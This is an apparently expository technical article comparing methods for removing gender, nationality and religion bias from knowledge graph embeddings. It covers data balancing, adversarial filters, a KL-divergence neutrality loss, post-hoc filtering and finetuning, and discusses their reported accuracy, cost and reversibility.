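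They also conclude that a model that returns more women than the data contain is "less biased than the data". But by their own test, a model is biased if it consistently returns too many people of either gender, so the retrained TransE model is biased towards women in football.

They first tried a less demanding method, SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by interpolating between existing ones. For instance, it produced vectors for new female physicists until there were as many female physicists as male football players. The predictions stayed unbalanced, probably because a point between two women's vectors lies in the same cluster as both.

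### Why history limits balancing

Balancing with real people works only if there are enough of them. Radstok and colleagues' DBpedia sample had 225 male sports managers and no female ones before balancing, and 188 men and 31 women afterward.

Presidents of the United States are the extreme case, because all of them have been men. Fisher, Mittal and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing knowledge graph embeddings*, point out that one could balance this profession only by inventing women or deleting the men. Inventing women would add false facts to the graph, and deleting the men would leave almost nothing to learn from. The two-sided update avoids this problem because it can make a person's vector neutral without any female presidents in the graph.

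Balancing several attributes at once makes the shortage worse. If a profession has to be balanced across two genders, 30 nationalities and 30 religions, there are 1,800 combinations to fill, and most professions in a graph don't have 1,800 people.

### Inventing people and deleting facts

Du and colleagues tried adding invented people to the data anyway. For each occupation with more men than women, they added dummy women, numbering half the difference. Each dummy had only two facts, a gender and the occupation. For occupations with more women, they added dummy men. They then retrained TransE and applied their group measure of bias again.

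The effect varied widely by profession. The bias of "physicist" fell by 90%, from 0.0216 to 0.0022, and that of "architect" fell by 41%. But the bias of "actor" shrank only from −0.0767 to −0.0653. The bias of "nurse" shrank by only 7%, from −0.0980 to −0.0916, even though the rule added 215 dummy men to the graph's 36 male and 466 female nurses, which raised the male share from 7% to 35%.

One possible reason is that a dummy person has only two facts, and training can fit both largely by moving the dummy's own vector, without moving "nurse" much. If the group measure also counts the dummies, part of the measured improvement may have little to do with real people.

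Deleting facts worked better. Du and colleagues used their influence estimates to find the triples that add most to an occupation's bias, removed up to 5,000 of them, and retrained. The bias fell sharply in their examples (mathematician, singer and artist), but hardly changed when they deleted the same number of random triples.

The drawback is that the deleted triples are true. For singers, about three quarters of the most influential triples link a person to a profession, and people with few recorded facts have the most influence. Making a male-leaning occupation more neutral therefore means deleting the recorded professions of some little-known men. Du and colleagues offer both strategies as illustrations and don't report how either affects the model's accuracy.

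### Filters that one can switch on and off

Adversarial training leaves the facts alone. Bose and Hamilton add a small neural network, called a filter, for each sensitive attribute. A person's vector goes through the filters for the attributes that it should hide, and the average of their outputs becomes the new vector. A second set of networks, the discriminators, tries to predict the attributes from this average. Training alternates between improving the discriminators and changing the vectors and filters so that the discriminators fail:

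$$L = L_{\text{facts}} + \lambda \sum_{k\in S}\log D_k$$

$L_{\text{facts}}$ is the usual loss for predicting facts, $S$ is the set of attributes to hide, and $D_k$ is the probability that discriminator $k$ assigns to the person's true value. The software picks a random $S$ at each step, so the filters learn to work in different combinations. With ten attributes, one trained model can produce 1,024 versions of each person's vector. This method suits the film site with a button for ignoring gender, since each user can choose what to hide.

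On the MovieLens ratings, training the filters on all three attributes reduced a new classifier's AUC for gender from 0.712 to 0.511, close to guessing. It also shrank the difference between the ratings predicted for men and women, but the typical error in predicted ratings rose from 0.865 to 1.01 stars.

Results were much worse on the knowledge graph FB15K-237, where the "sensitive" attributes were common type labels such as "award nominee". The AUC fell only from about 0.98 to between 0.77 and 0.81, while the average rank of the correct answer worsened from 285 to 542. Bose and Hamilton note that these labels are probably very relevant to the facts the model must predict, which makes this a harsh test. But gender and nationality are also relevant to many facts about people.

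### A loss with its minimum at the neutral point

Fisher and colleagues wanted a faster method that would work on a large knowledge graph. Dropping the gender triples wasn't enough here either. On FB15K, a benchmark with about 15,000 entities, a classifier could still recover gender with 85.3% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for always guessing the majority. They therefore kept these triples and used the model's own score function as the adversary.

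For each person in a training batch, the software computes the scores for "male" and "female" and turns them into probabilities. For religion, ethnicity and nationality it does the same with the 30 most common values. The extra loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between these probabilities and an even split. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical. The total loss is

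$$L = L_{\text{facts}} + w\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

where $w$ is the weight on neutrality.

For gender, this comes remarkably close to the two-sided update. If $m$ is again the "male" score minus the "female" score, the divergence for one person simplifies to

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \log\cosh\frac{m}{2}$$

and a training step on it changes the person's vector to

$$e_j' = e_j - \frac{\alpha w}{2}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial e_j}$$

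The gradient is the same as in the two-sided update, but the multiplier differs. The function tanh is zero at zero and otherwise has the same sign as $m$. With $w = 1$, someone with a gap of 3 gets a multiplier of −0.45, someone with a gap of 0.2 gets −0.05, and someone who scores as female is pushed towards "male". In the original update, the user chooses one direction and step size, and the formula does not stop the movement at the neutral point.

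The target split can be uneven. With 27% on "male" and 73% on "female", the minimum moves to $m \approx -1$, so the same loss could introduce a reverse bias. Fisher and colleagues mention uneven targets but tested only even ones.

This loss updates only the vectors of people. Training continues to update the gender relation and the vectors for "male" and "female" on the gender triples, so it can't satisfy the loss by making "male" and "female" identical. These updates also keep changing the direction that separates the genders, whereas a single update after training uses one fixed direction. If gender information remains in some other part of the people's vectors, training can move the gender vectors to use it, and the KL loss then removes it there too.

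But the gender triples also keep pulling people away from neutrality. Suppose each step on the KL loss comes with one ordinary step on a man's gender triple, and that only the scores for the two genders matter. The two forces balance at

$$m = \log\Big(1 + \frac{2}{w}\Big)$$

which is 1.10 for $w = 1$ and 0.02 for $w = 100$. In practice, the KL loss acts whenever a person appears in a batch, and the gender triple comes up only once per pass through the data, so actual gaps should be smaller. On FB3M, a graph of 3 million entities, Fisher and colleagues measured an average gap of 2.25 without the loss, 0.44 with a weight of 1, and 0.01 with a weight of 100.

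Attributes with many values are again difficult, since 30 religions, 30 ethnicities, 30 nationalities and two genders can remove up to 88 directions from a vector. On FB15K, the gap for ethnicity fell from 6.64 to 1.26 and then nearly stopped falling, however large the weight. The loss also ignores values outside the top 30, so it protects members of small religions less.

### Putting the information back where it is wanted

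A model with neutral vectors for people is worse at predicting which languages someone speaks, because it can no longer use nationality. Fisher and colleagues therefore learn an "attribute vector" for each value, such as "Catholic" or "female", and add it to the person's vector only when scoring approved facts. For example, the model adds the "Catholic" vector when scoring whether someone was pope, but not when scoring whether the same person was a banker.

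Someone has to write the whitelist of approved facts. For Freebase, Fisher and colleagues chose 60 relations and 128 professions by hand. Wikidata has about 12,000 professions, so they relied on rules such as approving religion for any job whose description contains the word "divine". This gave 1,411 approved professions. People can dispute these choices, as they can any list of legitimate associations, but the choices are explicit and a user can change them.

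The attribute vectors raised MRR on the approved relations by a median of about 25% on FB15K, 6% on FB3M and 12% on Wikidata. But they help only people whose attribute is recorded, and only a tiny minority have a recorded ethnicity.

### Accuracy and training time

The table compares the models on FB15K. "Gender recovered" is the accuracy of a neural network that predicts gender from the finished vectors.

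| Model | MRR | Correct answer in top ten | Seconds per epoch | Gender recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TransE | 0.680 | 87.1% | 68.4 | 99.0% |
| KL loss and attribute vectors | 0.679 | 86.1% | 89.4 | 76.7% |
| Bose and Hamilton's filters | 0.426 | 65.5% | 533.3 | 93.4% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Over 50 epochs, these times add up to about 57 minutes, 75 minutes and 7.4 hours.

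On FB15K, the KL loss removed the gender information that the network could use, with almost no drop in MRR. The network's 76.7% accuracy is exactly the majority gender's share, so it apparently classified everyone as male. But accuracy can miss remaining gender information, because a network that classifies everyone as male may still give most men a slightly higher score than most women. An AUC would have detected that difference.

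The filters did badly on every measure. Fisher and colleagues attribute this to the averaging, arguing that a filter for religion lets gender through, so mixing its output with that of the gender filter brings gender back. This can't be the main problem for gender, because the network predicted gender just as well (93.3%) when only the gender filter was on. Bose and Hamilton's discriminators also test the averaged vector, so training penalizes every active filter for what it leaks. A more likely cause is the weight on the adversary. To keep the filters' accuracy up, Fisher and colleagues used what appears to be a weight of 10, where Bose and Hamilton normally use 1,000. The comparison is therefore unfair to the filters on bias, but it is more convincing on accuracy, which was poor even at the low weight.

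### What went wrong on Wikidata

On Wikidata, the KL loss hardly hid gender. The average gap between the scores for a person's true and false gender fell from 2.06 to 0.49, but the network's accuracy at predicting gender fell only from 99.8% to 97.9%. Its accuracy for religion fell from 84.3% to 69.4%, compared with 38.1% for always guessing the most common religion.

A smaller gap doesn't hide anyone's gender if the two groups still don't overlap. If every man has a gap between 0.2 and 0.3 and every woman has one between −0.3 and −0.2, the sign alone reveals everyone's gender. The KL loss also depends only on the score function's output, so it doesn't penalize patterns that a simple score misses but a neural network can use.

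The immediate cause was probably the weight. Fisher and colleagues had tuned it on FB15K, where 1 was enough for gender. Training on FB3M with that weight failed in the same way, and the network again recovered gender 97.9% of the time. Raising the weight to 100 lowered this to 78.8%, against a majority rate of 77.8%, while MRR fell from 0.693 to 0.684. They didn't repeat the Wikidata run because it took too much computation, having covered 283 million triples in about ten hours on a machine with 64 processors. That run also had only 10 epochs, compared with 50 for the other graphs, which may have left too little time for the people's vectors to adjust to the moving gender direction.

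The method succeeded on the two graphs where its designers adjusted the weight after checking for leftover gender information, and failed on the one where they didn't. Anyone who uses it should plan for several full training runs and test the vectors with a classifier at least as powerful as any model that will use them later.

### Filtering vectors that already exist

An adversary doesn't have to be there from the start. Arduini and colleagues train a filter on finished vectors, with the loss

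$$L = \lambda\,\|F(e) - e\|^2 + \log D(F(e))$$

averaged over people. $F$ is the filter and $D$ is the probability that a discriminator gives to the person's true gender. The first term keeps each new vector close to the old one, and the second rewards the filter for hiding gender. This approach needs the vectors and a gender label for each training example, but none of the original triples, and it works with any embedding model.

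Arduini and colleagues tested it on Americans in DBpedia, using about 200,000 triples and 44 occupations. For TransH, a classifier's accuracy in predicting gender fell from 67% to between 44 and 54%, while its accuracy in predicting occupation stayed at 48 to 49%. For TransD, gender accuracy fell from 68% to about 50%, but occupation accuracy also fell, from 49% to between 41 and 44%. They describe the occupation results as unharmed, which is fair only for TransH.

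The 44% for gender is below chance, so the figures are probably uncertain by several points. A more serious problem is that the test measures whether gender can be recovered and occupations can still be predicted, but not whether the predicted occupations became less biased. It also doesn't check whether the filtered vectors still work with the model's relation vectors, which the filter never uses.

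### Finetuning against adversarial training

Chuang and colleagues tested their own version of the two-sided update on three graphs and also ran the KL method. The table uses the same prediction and accuracy gaps as their finetuning test.

| Graph | MRR: finetuned | MRR: adversarial | Prediction gap: finetuned | Prediction gap: adversarial | Accuracy gap: finetuned | Accuracy gap: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
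| FB15K-237 | 0.159 | 0.135 | 0.0119 | 0.0233 | 0.0064 | 0.0261 |
| Pokec | 0.070 | 0.122 | 0.0003 | 0.0590 | 0.0002 | 0.0067 |
| Basketball players | 0.226 | 0.276 | 0.0428 | 0.0857 | 0.2584 | 0.1514 |

Finetuning had a smaller gap than adversarial training in five of six cases, but adversarial training had a higher MRR on two of the three graphs. On FB15K-237 and Pokec, the adversarial model's gaps were larger than those of ordinary TransE.

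Finetuning is clearly better only on FB15K-237, where its MRR is higher too.

### The 2025 graph benchmark

These experiments date from 2019 to 2022. Sasaki tested newer methods on Wikidata and on people from DBpedia and YAGO, another large knowledge graph. For DBpedia and YAGO, the networks classified people as belonging either to politics, government, education and academia or to arts and entertainment, and the sensitive attribute was whether a person's nationality was Western or non-Western.

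In the table, FairGNN trains against an adversary, undersampling leaves out part of the data to balance it, and FairDrop deletes links that lead to biased predictions. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the network puts each of the two groups in the first category.

| Method | YAGO: accuracy | YAGO: gap | DBpedia: accuracy | DBpedia: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 69.9% | 24.4 | 54.9% | 10.0 |
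| FairGNN | 66.5% | 18.8 | 56.7% | 13.9 |
| Undersampling | 69.5% | 23.6 | 56.7% | 11.9 |
| FairDrop | 61.6% | 12.5 | 56.0% | 7.1 |

On YAGO, FairDrop halved the gap but lost eight points of accuracy, while training against an adversary reduced the gap less and lost less accuracy. The DBpedia results mean little because accuracy was no better than always guessing the larger category, which would be right about 61% of the time. On Wikidata, FairGNN's gap was only 0.2 points, but its accuracy was also no better than guessing.

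Across the benchmark's methods, network types and rules for when to stop training, more accurate models tended to have wider gaps on all three knowledge graphs, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.87. The stopping rule accounted for nearly half of the variation in the gaps, about as much as the choice of method, so a method tested with only one stopping rule can look much better or worse than it is.

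For text, too, changing the data can work better than adversarial training. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) found that removing explicit gender information from biographies made a recruitment model fairer than adversarial training did, with similar average recall. With adversarial training and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, recall among the top 100 candidates was still 96% for men and 57% for women.

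### Cost, data and reversibility

Finetuning a graph's vectors takes one small calculation per person. It needs only the trained vectors and the score function, so it works for someone who has downloaded a model without its training data. Retraining needs every triple, and balancing the data needs extra people as well. Arduini and colleagues' filter is in between, since it needs gender labels but not the triples.

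For an operator who retrains regularly anyway, the KL loss adds little computation. On FB15K it added 4% to the time per epoch, or 31% with the attribute vectors. Finding the right weight for the loss takes the most computation, because each value tried requires a full training run.

Finetuning is also the easiest method to undo, since one only has to keep the old vectors. Bose and Hamilton's filters can be switched off, but the underlying vectors were trained together with them and may not match those of an ordinary model. A model trained with the KL loss has no earlier version. The attribute vectors restore some of the information, but getting the ordinary predictions back requires training a second model.
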